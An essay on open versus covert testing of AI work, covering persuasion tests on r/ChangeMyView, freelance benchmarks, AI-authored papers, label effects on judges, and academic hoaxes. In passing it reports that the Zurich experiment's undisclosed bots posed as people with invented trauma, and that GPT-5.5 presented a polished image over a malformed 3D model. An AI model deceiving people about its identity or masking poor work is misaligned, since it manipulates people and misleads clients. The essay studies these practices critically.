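OpenAI has tested persuasion with material from r/ChangeMyView, the forum in the Zurich experiment, without posting anything there. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Used Reddit to Test AI Persuasion Techniques*, OpenAI collects posts from the forum and has its models write replies meant to change the poster's mind. Human evaluators then judge how persuasive the replies are, and OpenAI compares the results with human replies to the same posts.

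OpenAI (2024) included the test in its safety report on o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. A random reply from o1 or one of the related models, all old by now, had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of seeming more persuasive than a random human reply. OpenAI counts only results above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance". According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, ChatGPT-3.5 had reached only the 38th percentile in 2022.

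The percentile is easy to misread because it compares the model with a random reply, and many forum replies are poor. If a post drew 20 human replies, about three would still be rated more persuasive than one from a model at the 85th percentile. The evaluators also judged persuasiveness without being the people whose views were challenged, while the Zurich researchers counted posters who said a reply had changed their minds. OpenAI's test can therefore show that a model argues better than a typical user, but not how many people it would convince.

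A practical advantage of open tests is that developers can run them before releasing a model, without first trying it on forum users. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the company gave human raters a nearly finished version of the model in its persuasion tests and treated the findings as valid for the released version.

However, only the evaluators can agree to take part. The people who wrote the archived posts were arguing with each other, and a company later used their words to test a product. OpenAI says the test is separate from its licensing deal with Reddit, so the deal doesn't settle the question of their consent. Still, reusing an old public post imposes much less on its author than sending them a bot with an invented trauma.

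### Freelance jobs that clients have already bought

A secret test in a freelance market would mean selling AI work to clients who think they have hired a person. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark that instead uses 240 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the original brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it.

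When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 still led when Yanakiev (2026) checked the leaderboard on 7 September. Both companies have since released stronger models.

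An early figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, notes that counting the missing projects as failures would lower the figure to 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

The evaluators know which work is the AI's because they compare it with a human reference, so any prejudice against AI lowers its score. A secret sale would avoid this, but the organisers could also largely fix it by showing the two works unlabelled and in random order. The comparison may also be stricter than a market, because a client might accept work that is slightly worse than a professional's if it is cheaper.

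But a sale can also be too lenient a test. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was crude and malformed. A buyer who looked only at the picture might have paid, whereas the benchmark's evaluators open the underlying files.

Researchers could avoid the need for consent if AI could do the judging. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which it had tuned on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones.

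An employer can also test AI on the work its staff do. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked them by the standards it sets for people. The two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. These judges need no invented reward, because an employer already wants to know what it can hand over to a machine. However, Epoch AI is only one employer, and an unusual one because it studies AI.

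*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks in these benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a whole occupation. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out work that requires talking to the client. Researchers could test such work openly by recruiting clients who agree that either a person or an AI may do it, and promising that a person will redo it if they reject the result.

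### Venues that invite AI work

Some venues ask for AI work, so nobody has to submit it secretly. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors of its papers. AI systems also did the first round of reviewing, and human experts assessed the leading papers. Authors had to disclose how much people had contributed at each stage, which makes the entries more useful to researchers than a secret submission, where only the tester knows how the work was made.

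An acceptance at the conference is weak evidence about how AI papers compare with human ones, because it had no ordinary human papers as a baseline and AI reviewers made many of the early judgements. The French prize for machine-made novels also lacks a human baseline. Organisers who want to help measure how AI work compares with human work should mix unlabelled entries of both kinds, as the Santa Barbara story contest did, and invite enough of each for a meaningful comparison.

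### Questions that willing judges cannot answer

People who volunteer may be unusual, have less at stake than in their ordinary work, and know that someone is studying them. How much this matters depends on the research question.

| Question | Can an open test answer it? |
|---|---|
| Do judges prefer human or AI work when they don't know which is which? | Yes, if a warning affects both kinds equally |
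| How much does an AI label change a score? | Yes |
| Can judges recognise AI work when they try? | Yes |
| Do judges notice AI work when nobody has told them to look? | No |
| How often would a particular venue accept AI work? | Only roughly |

The Reading exam study needed secrecy to answer the fourth question. For the last question, a researcher can ask editors which stories they would print, but a hypothetical yes doesn't require them to give up space in the magazine or pay a fee.

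Researchers can raise the stakes of an open test. Kessler and colleagues suggest asking employers to guarantee interviews to some of the real candidates. Editors could promise a full reading and a personal reply to the writers of their three best matches. Low stakes may also matter less than critics fear. The employers in the hiring study spent a median of 18 seconds on each invented résumé, which is within the published estimates of about 7 to 45 seconds for real ones.

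Employers who knew they were in a study still showed some bias. They spent less time on the later résumés in each block of ten and discriminated more when rating them, which may mean that people find it hard to stay on their guard. The evidence is only suggestive, because discrimination was no greater in the second half of the session than in the first.

Bias from volunteering is harder to correct for. Suppose a fifth of editors agree to take part and rate AI stories half a point below human ones, while those who refuse would have rated them two points below. The true average gap is 1.7 points, more than three times the gap the researchers measure. Researchers can check for this by offering a better reward to a randomly chosen half of the editors. If more editors in that half join and the gap there is larger, reluctant editors probably judge AI work more harshly. But open tests can reach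 people whom secret ones can't, such as the employers in the Pennsylvania study, who hire through universities and rarely look at unsolicited résumés. The same is largely true of editors who read only what literary agents send them.

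## Do judges decide differently when told?

An open test works only if judges who know about it decide roughly as they otherwise would. They may decide differently because they know researchers are studying them (an observer effect), because they have heard that some entries may be AI-made (a warning effect), or because they know which entry is AI-made (the label effect). Most experiments have measured the label effect, which can be large. But a tester can avoid it by leaving off the label, which takes much less secrecy than hiding the whole test.

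### What an AI label does to a rating

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers gave people creative writing by ChatGPT and varied whether the readers believed AI had written it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, disclosure lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

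Even a 6.2% penalty can keep a story off a shortlist. Suppose scores for the 900 stories in the Ruth Ganley contest are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 12. A story worth 88 points would come about 9th and make the shortlist of twelve. With the penalty, it would score 82.5 and come about 27th.

The finding in *Know Your Author* that labels made no reliable difference doesn't contradict this. Its 254 readers rated AI-labelled stories 0.20 points below human-labelled ones on a seven-point scale. With about 80 readers in each of those groups, the margin of error was about 0.44 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a 6.2% penalty, which would be 0.29 points. Readers typically guessed that the same text had taken 148 minutes to write when it had a human label and 6 minutes when it had an AI label, and those who guessed longer times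 also tended to enjoy the story more. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories than the human-labelled ones, while enthusiasts showed little or no such preference, so a jury's reaction to a label may depend a lot on its members' attitudes to AI.

In *The human-authorship halo*, 556 people saw pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the better match for a given style. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels. The researchers report the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the two labelled conditions as the bias. For a tester, the comparison with the unlabelled condition is more useful. Correct labels lowered the AI's share by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. A human pen name may therefore give AI work an advantage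 over an anonymous entry. The advantage would probably be smaller for Ruth Ganley, because the study's false label credited the AI passage to a celebrated author.

How carefully people judge may matter as well. Viewers in *Where does the bias begin?* rated art either under a heavy mental load or with time to deliberate. Under load, they rated works labeled as AI only slightly lower than works labeled as human (5.27 against 5.39). The gap was about four times as large when they could deliberate. If the same is true of fiction, an AI label would lower ratings less when a volunteer is reading quickly through hundreds of stories than when three novelists are debating the last twelve.

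### The chatbot that sold as well as a person

The most dramatic result comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment on sales calls by Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Other customers were told only after the conversation or after buying something, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019). This later disclosure reduced sales less than disclosure before the conversation.

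This penalty is more than ten times the one for creative writing, but the two percentages measure different things. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and had shorter calls, so disclosure changed the sales pitch as well as their opinion of it, whereas a juror who learns that AI wrote a story still reads the same story. A purchase is also a yes-or-no decision, so a modest drop in interest can make many hesitant buyers refuse.

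Another possible reason is that the customers were making real purchases, whereas participants in the writing experiments knew they were in a study and may have tried to look fair. If so, online experiments understate the label effect. Nobody can tell from these results whether this is the reason, because the studies also differ in task, technology and stakes.

### AI reviewers and the AI-use statement

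From 2027, every paper submitted to ICLR must include a section on how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 ICLR submissions, replaced only the text of that section and had six AI models review the versions. They collected 23,652 reviews in October and November 2026.

The statements ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Those in between described AI help with grammar, with code and with the research. In an "agent" version, AI had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step. The table gives the average change in a paper's rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the statement that the authors had used no AI. The models gave these ratings without writing a review first.

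| AI reviewer | Help with writing | AI agent did the research, authors reviewed it | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

No reviewer significantly penalised help with writing, and those tested on help with code or research did not penalise that either. All six penalised a paper by AI alone. The drop for the agent statement was statistically significant only with Jev, Sonnet and Argon.

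Even these small drops could cost authors a place. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and changed one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement. Jev, Sonnet and Argon then rejected between 8 and 18 percentage points more of those papers than they did when they simply reviewed them again without the change. (Each statement had only one wording, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to the phrasing. "AI did everything" was also the only statement of AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility.)

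The study is about machines, but machines already help with a lot of human reviewing, and they may be more sensitive to labels than people. When 13 AI models did the Queneau task in *The human-authorship halo*, swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 percentage points, 2.5 times as much as it moved people's. As far as Leysen and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They cite one experiment in which machine learning experts rated abstracts written by people, by AI or by both. Experts who knew which was which gave all three kinds higher ratings than experts who had to guess. If that holds more widely, a warning can also lower ratings by making judges unsure who wrote the work.

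### Warned judges and false alarms

In a 1973 article in *Science*, the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people had got into psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices. He also described a follow-up at a teaching hospital whose staff doubted they would make such a mistake. Rosenhan told them that one or more impostors would seek admission over the next three months, but he sent none. He asked the staff to rate how likely each new patient was to be an impostor. For 41 of the 193 patients they rated, at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was an impostor. For 19, a psychiatrist and another staff member were both suspicious.

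Rosenhan's result makes a good story about what warnings do, but it is weak evidence. He gives no figure for how many patients the staff would have suspected without a warning. The count of 41 also depends on how many people rated each patient. If ten people rated each patient, and each independently and wrongly accused 2.3% of patients, about 21% of patients would be accused by at least one person, which is the share he reported.

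Rosenhan's honesty is also in serious doubt. According to Undark's (2019) review of Susannah Cahalan's book *The Great Pretender*, Cahalan could find only two of the impostors Rosenhan had recruited for the original study, and their accounts differ from his in important ways. The sociologist Andrew Scull (2020), in *How a fraudulent experiment set psychiatry back decades*, calls the study one of the greatest scientific frauds of recent history. These doubts concern the hospital admissions rather than the follow-up, but the follow-up also depends on Rosenhan's word about a hospital he did not name.

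In recent studies, people looking for AI work mistook much human work for it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or AI. Participants judged 37% of the human pictures to be AI work. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 readers judged 45% of the human poems to be AI work, although the poets included Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average do not reliably beat chance at telling AI content from human content.

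These participants had to guess about every item, and about half the items were AI-made. The ICBINB reviewers who assessed The AI Scientist's papers had been told only that 3 of 43 submissions came from AI, so they probably suspected far fewer. But when AI entries are rare, most suspicion falls on human work. If reviewers suspected one paper in ten regardless of who wrote it, they would suspect four of the 40 human papers and most likely none of the AI ones. Suspicion may also fall unevenly on human writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) relays accounts from an autistic professor and an autistic student, both falsely accused of using AI. The student thought her "formulaic" style might have been the reason.

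Some judges suspect AI authorship even when nobody has told them to look for it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, none of them prompted by a researcher. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of the reviews overall, 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow. A secret test therefore measures how judges decide with the suspicion they already have, and that level of suspicion will differ between venues and change over time.

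### How far a warning moves the comparison

A warning shifts the comparison only if judges suspect one kind of entry more than the other. Chen and colleagues provide figures for estimating the shift for poems, assuming that suspicion lowers a score as much as a label would. Readers suspected 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones. In other groups of the same experiment, telling readers that a poem was by a named poet instead of an AI program raised its rating by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. The shift is then

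(0.39 − 0.45) × (−0.81) ≈ +0.05,

a tiny gain for the AI. If readers had spotted AI poems as well as people spotted AI pictures, suspecting 58% of the AI work and 37% of the human work, the AI would have lost 0.17 points. Labelling every poem correctly would have cost it the full 0.81. So even making judges guess about each entry does much less to distort the comparison than a label does.

The least certain assumption in this calculation is that suspecting a work is AI-made affects its rating the way an AI label does. Readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI, which is close to the label effect, but they may have believed some poems were human because they liked them. In the picture test, 76.6% of people thought their own favourite was human-made, compared with 54.6% of other people looking at the same pictures. If enjoyment shapes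 the guess, suspicion lowers an entry's rating less than the calculation assumes, and a warning distorts the comparison even less.

AI labels also have a different effect in a mixed set. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical human-written Airbnb profiles, where an AI label lowered trust only if people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. It also reports that putting warnings on some items makes the unmarked ones more credible. Openly labelling contest entries could therefore raise the ratings of human work as well as lower those of AI work. This problem doesn't arise when judges are warned about AI entries but not told which they are, because no entry carries a label.

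A warning can also change the human entries if it reaches their writers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) tested this by warning some writers about AI detection. Judges then compared 1,999 pairs of texts, each with one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The effect is small, but an organiser can easily avoid it by warning the judges after the deadline for entries.

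### What researchers know about observer effects

No experiment seems to have given the same entries to two groups of prize jurors or peer reviewers and told only one that researchers were studying its decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of discrimination, and it is mixed. Legislators in Landgrave's study discriminated less when they faced possible publicity, but employers in Kessler's study still showed some bias although they knew they were being studied.

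Someone under observation in a discrimination study can guess which answer will look respectable, but a juror scoring a short story usually can't unless they guess that the study is about AI. The effect could then go either way, because one juror might be generous to avoid looking prejudiced and another might be harsh to avoid being fooled. The ICBINB reviewers learned about the experiment and the AI papers from the same notice, so their case can't be used to separate the effects of knowing each.

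A conference could measure the effect without any AI papers by telling a random half of its reviewers that researchers will analyse their scores, then comparing the scores of the two halves. The difference may be small in machine learning, where reviewers already have reason to think they might be studied. Leysen and colleagues mention a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025 and another randomised experiment on reviewers at ICML in 2026. Prize jurors have been studied much less, so the difference may be larger among them.

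### Munger's objection to the Reddit experiment

In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the Zurich researchers ran the same experiment as OpenAI's persuasion test, with the same basic data, but on the live forum. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the subjects' belief that they were talking to real people. Munger thinks this added very little, since everyone already knew what language models could do.

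Defenders of the field test can answer that this belief is what they need to measure. Someone who uses bots to sway a forum won't label them, and Luo and colleagues found that people treat the same chatbot very differently when they know it is one. If everyone in a test knows the comments are written by AI, the test could badly underestimate what undisclosed bots can do.

The answer is right about the question, but the experiment could not settle it. To find out how much a belief contributes, researchers have to compare people who hold it with people who don't. The Zurich team labelled none of its comments, so nobody can tell how many of the deltas depended on the posters' mistaken belief. Comparing the results with OpenAI's doesn't help, because OpenAI's raters were not defending their own opinions. For the same reason, Munger's claim that the belief was the only difference is too strong.

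Researchers could measure the effect of believing that an opponent is an AI by recruiting volunteers who agree in advance that some of what they hear may be misleading. All the volunteers would debate the same model, but researchers would tell half that their opponent was a person and half that it was an AI. Because the model's instructions would be the same for both groups, a difference in how many people changed their minds would come from what they believed about their opponent. The volunteers would know they were in a study, so how well the results carry over to a real forum depends on how much that knowledge affects people's responses, which nobody has measured.

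### How much secrecy each effect requires

To avoid the label effect, a tester only has to submit the work without a label. If the rules require an AI-use statement, the organiser can collect it and withhold it from the judges. Leysen and colleagues suggest that venues consider doing this anyway when AI does the reviewing. Hiding the statement from the organiser too would not improve the measurement.

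Judging by the figures for poems and pictures, a comparison between AI and human entries would probably remain valid if judges were warned, too. Some questions do need unwarned judges, such as how often people notice AI work without prompting, and organisers can provide those judges. Unlike outsiders, organisers can also warn a random half of the panel and measure the effect of the warning directly, which would do more to settle this dispute than another secret entry.

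Any observer effect disappears only when the judges don't know about the study, but the organiser can still know and agree to it. A tester needs to keep the study secret from the organiser too only when it tests the organiser's own behaviour, such as whether a conference's checks would catch an AI paper or whether an editor who runs a small magazine alone would print an AI poem.

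## What an acceptance proves

An acceptance alone can't show whether the work was good or the judging was poor. A hoaxer who gets a sham paper into a journal assumes the paper is bad and concludes that the journal has low standards, while a company that gets an AI-written paper into a conference assumes the judges are competent and concludes that the paper is good. Each conclusion needs separate evidence for the assumption behind it.

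Academics have argued about hoaxes for more than forty years, and many of the mistakes they found apply to tests of AI too.

### Five hoaxes and their missing comparisons

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took one article by researchers at prestigious departments from each of 12 well-regarded American psychology journals and resubmitted it to the same journal 18 to 32 months after publication. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission, which stopped three of the articles. The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

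It is tempting to conclude that reviewers look down on unknown authors. But these journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had drawn lots at that rate, they would have turned down at least eight of the nine papers 44% of the time. To show that the names mattered, Peters and Ceci needed to resubmit other articles under equally prestigious names, and they didn't. (A journal that might as well draw lots has a serious problem too, but it isn't snobbery.)

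The best-known hoax tested a single journal. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal describes sending *Social Text* an article that drew progressive political lessons from quantum gravity and was full of deliberate nonsense. The editors printed it in 1996 without consulting a physicist. Sokal called this an "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment but still concluded that parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy. One article in one journal can't support that conclusion. Sokal later said that publication proved only a lapse by the editors of one rather marginal journal.

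In 2005, three graduate students at MIT automated the writing of nonsense papers with SCIgen, a program that slots computer science jargon into ready-made sentence patterns. They sent two of its papers to a conference. MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reports that the organisers rejected one and accepted the other as a "non-reviewed paper". The acceptance is therefore not evidence of how well reviewers judge papers. One of the students, Max Krohn, says in MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled scientific journals* that the conference was known for loose standards.

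Other people then used SCIgen to get papers published. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* reports 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimates that such papers make up 75 in every million computing papers. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers journals and conferences rejected, so their acceptance rate is unknown.

Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) describes a much larger test by John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*. Bohannon wrote a dull paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and gave it errors that any competent reviewer should catch. A program varied the molecule, the lichen and the type of cancer cell, so hundreds of journals received different papers with the same scientific content. Of 304 open-access journals, 157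 accepted the paper and 98 rejected it, so 62% of those that decided accepted it. infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013) reports that reviewers at only 36 journals identified the main flaws, and that 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway.

This is the best design of the five. Because Bohannon had planted the errors, every acceptance was a mistake, whatever other journals would have done. But the test can't show that open access was to blame, because it included no subscription journals for comparison. Bohannon considered including them but thought they would take too long to reply. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, suggests comparing open-access journals with subscription journals of similar age and impact, though he expects the open-access journals would still have accepted more. Also, 137 of the 304 journals came from a list of possibly predatory publishers, so the 62%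 acceptance rate is not a fair estimate for open-access journals in general.

In 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian revealed that they had written 20 papers with absurd or unethical arguments for journals in fields they called "grievance studies", such as gender studies. By their own count in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), journals had accepted seven papers, the trio had given up on six, and seven could still have been accepted when press attention ended the project early. The final acceptance rate could have been between 35% and 70%.

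Those percentages also count papers, not submissions. The trio sent some papers to another journal after a rejection and revised others as reviewers advised. Their early, more obvious hoaxes failed. *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020) concludes that the trio learned fairly quickly how to write an acceptable article by following reviewers' advice, and that the line between a hoax and a serious paper gradually blurred. Similarly, if an AI paper is accepted after two rounds of suggestions from reviewers, some of the credit belongs to them.

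### Blaming a field without a control

The trio admitted that their study was not "particularly controlled". They said it gave excellent reasons to doubt the rigour of some work in these fields, but didn't show that academia as a whole was corrupt. A critic in Times Higher Education objected that they had tested no other fields, so nobody could tell whether the problem was specific to these.

To blame a field, a tester needs four acceptance rates: for flawed and sound papers in the field under attack, and for flawed and sound papers in another field. If *a* stands for an acceptance rate, the attacked field's extra tolerance of flaws is

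[*a*(attacked, flawed) − *a*(attacked, sound)] − [*a*(other, flawed) − *a*(other, sound)].

Suppose, to invent some figures, that gender studies journals accept 35% of flawed papers and economics journals accept 10%, while both accept 40% of sound papers. The gender studies journals are then 25 percentage points more tolerant of flaws. If economics journals also accept 35% of flawed papers, the difference is zero. The trio measured only one of these four rates, the acceptance of flawed papers by gender studies journals.

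The political scientist Yascha Mounk replies, in a passage that a commenter quotes under Crooked Timber's *Hoaxes in general* (2018), that bad scholarship in other fields doesn't excuse it here. He is right that a field which can't tell scholarship from nonsense has a problem, even if other fields have it too. But the trio also blamed the problem on these journals favouring fashionable politics over truth, and testing that explanation requires a comparison with journals in other fields.

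Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2021), in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, defend their methods and say that the project should not be understood as a set of hoaxes. According to Cole (2021), in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, they explained the missing control by saying that rigorous scholarship takes several months to produce. That is a fair reason for not learning another field, such as economics, well enough to test its journals. But they and Sokal could have used an easier control by sending the same kind of journal an equally weak paper with a politically unwelcome conclusion. If the journals had accepted that as well, flattery could not have explained the acceptances.

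Cole, a cognitive scientist, thinks a more basic fault of the project is that the trio never checked that their ideas were absurd. Cole and a colleague showed 400 adults a short summary of one accepted paper's argument that bodybuilding should make room for displays of fat bodies. Only 9.8% called it ludicrous, and most agreed with it. The summary left out the paper's stranger claims, such as that fat bodybuilding is already a sport, so this result doesn't show that the whole paper was reasonable. Still, a hoaxer's claim that the work is bad needs outside confirmation, as does a company's claim that its judges are good.

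Invented data may also have helped the papers get accepted. Cole reports that five of the 20 contained made-up results and that three of the seven accepted papers were empirical. If those three were among the five, journals accepted 60% of the papers with invented data and 27% of the rest. With so few papers, a gap at least that large in favour of data would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Still, journals favour papers with data, and an editor who accepts a paper for its striking results need not share its politics.

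The trio compared themselves to people who test border control with fake passports. Cole replies that border agents look for fakes all day, whereas reviewers assume authors are honest. This makes an acceptance weak evidence that reviewers can't detect fabrication, since they may not have tried. It also means reviewers trust an AI system's reported results in the same way.

### Portland State's ruling on editors and reviewers

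Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University in Oregon, whose ethics board considered the project in December 2018. Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), by his two co-authors, quotes the university's letters. The board decided that the project was research under the federal rules because it was a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. It also counted the journal editors and reviewers as human subjects, because the trio had collected data about them by communicating with them. Boghossian had no approved protocol, which the university's vice-president for research called "a clear violation of the policies of your employer". The university barred him from research on people, at least until he completed training.

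OPB's *Longtime PSU instructor quits citing harassment lack of free speech* (2021) describes this as a finding of research misconduct, but the letters treat misconduct as a separate matter. Another committee was examining whether the trio had fabricated data, and had unanimously called a paper about dog parks an unambiguous example of fabrication.

The co-authors objected that nobody can audit journals after asking for their consent. This confuses consent with approval, since federal rules let a review board waive consent, and Boghossian never asked for a waiver. The co-authors argued more persuasively that the university's own guidelines exempted the reviewers because they were anonymous. A writer in Times Higher Education asked whether the hoax was research at all.

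If the project produced general knowledge about whole fields, it looks like research on the people who make decisions in them. Treating it as satire or journalism about seven acceptances may avoid that conclusion, but it then supports much smaller claims. The co-authors thanked the board, somewhat sarcastically, for officially recognising their work as research.

The ruling was one university's decision about one employee. Boghossian's partners worked outside academia, as Times Higher Education notes, and the board had no authority over them. The University of Reading classed its secret exam test as quality assurance, but the researchers had shown their protocol to the ethics lead beforehand. Academics who secretly submit AI work to a journal may find that a board considers the reviewers research subjects, as Portland State's did.

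### One success in three

In the AI Scientist test, one of three AI papers scored well enough to get into a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Suppose each paper had the same 70% chance as a typical submission, independently of the others. The probability that none would succeed is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the probability that exactly one would is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189, for a total of 21.6%. A system whose papers were as good as the typical submission would therefore do this badly or worse in about one in five tests.

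The result is also compatible with a much worse system. With one success in three papers, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%. At the lower end, three papers would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, they would produce at most one success only 2.5% of the time. Every rate in between is plausible by the usual standard, so the test provides almost no information about how often the system's papers would pass.

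Autoscience's three acceptances out of four give an interval from 19% to 99%, which overlaps most of the other company's. Even if the papers, the tracks and the amount of human help had been the same, nobody could have told from these counts which company had the better system.

Lu and colleagues point out that only one of their three papers was accepted and that the main conference accepted 32% of submissions, a much smaller share than the workshop. But news reports focused on an AI paper having passed at all. If three typical papers were submitted to the workshop, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. If each had only a 20% chance, at least one would still be accepted 49% of the time. Readers should therefore expect at least one acceptance from a good system, and not be very surprised by one from a poor system.

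A single acceptance is enough to prove that a fully AI-generated paper can satisfy reviewers at such a workshop, which someone might have doubted before the test. It doesn't show how often this would happen.

### How selection inflates a result

Suppose 5% of the stories a company's model writes are good enough for the shortlist of a typical contest. The company wants publicity, so it improves its chances in three ways.

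The model now writes 20 stories for each contest, and staff enter the one they like best. How much this helps depends on how well their taste matches the judges'. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found a correlation of 0.55 between the average scores that two committees gave the same papers. Suppose staff and judges agree to the same extent and scores are normally distributed. In the staff's opinion, the best of 20 stories is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the model's typical story. In the judges' opinion, the chosen story's average advantage is 0.55 times that, or about 1.03 standard deviations. The shortlist requires 1.64, but the judges' scores vary around that average, so the chosen story is shortlisted about 24% of the time, up from 5% without the selection.

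Next, the company enters ten contests, with a new batch of 20 stories for each. The probability of at least one shortlisting is

1 − (1 − 0.24)¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

The entrant can expect two or three shortlistings on average. It then announces them and doesn't mention the other contests. The announcement can be entirely true, but readers hear only about the AI system's successes and don't learn that 95% of its stories aren't good enough.

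Choosing the best of a model's stories is not cheating in itself, since human writers also pick their best story and send it to many magazines. If the company claims that its model and staff together can produce a shortlisted story, the result supports that claim. But it would be wrong to give the model all the credit, or to compare a story chosen from 20 with the only story a beginner has ever finished.

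Staff time no longer has to limit how many outputs a company can sift. Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and tested it on papers from 2025 that its underlying model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as one human committee predicting another's decisions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A tester with such a tool could generate thousands of papers and submit only those it ranks highest. Lu and colleagues say that people did the filtering for the workshop. They entered no other venue and reported all three outcomes, so of the three methods, only selection among outputs inflated their result.

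### When two panels judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much luck affects whether a paper is accepted. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees each review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. They copied a random tenth of the papers, doubled the usual number of reviewers, and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment in detail.

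| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

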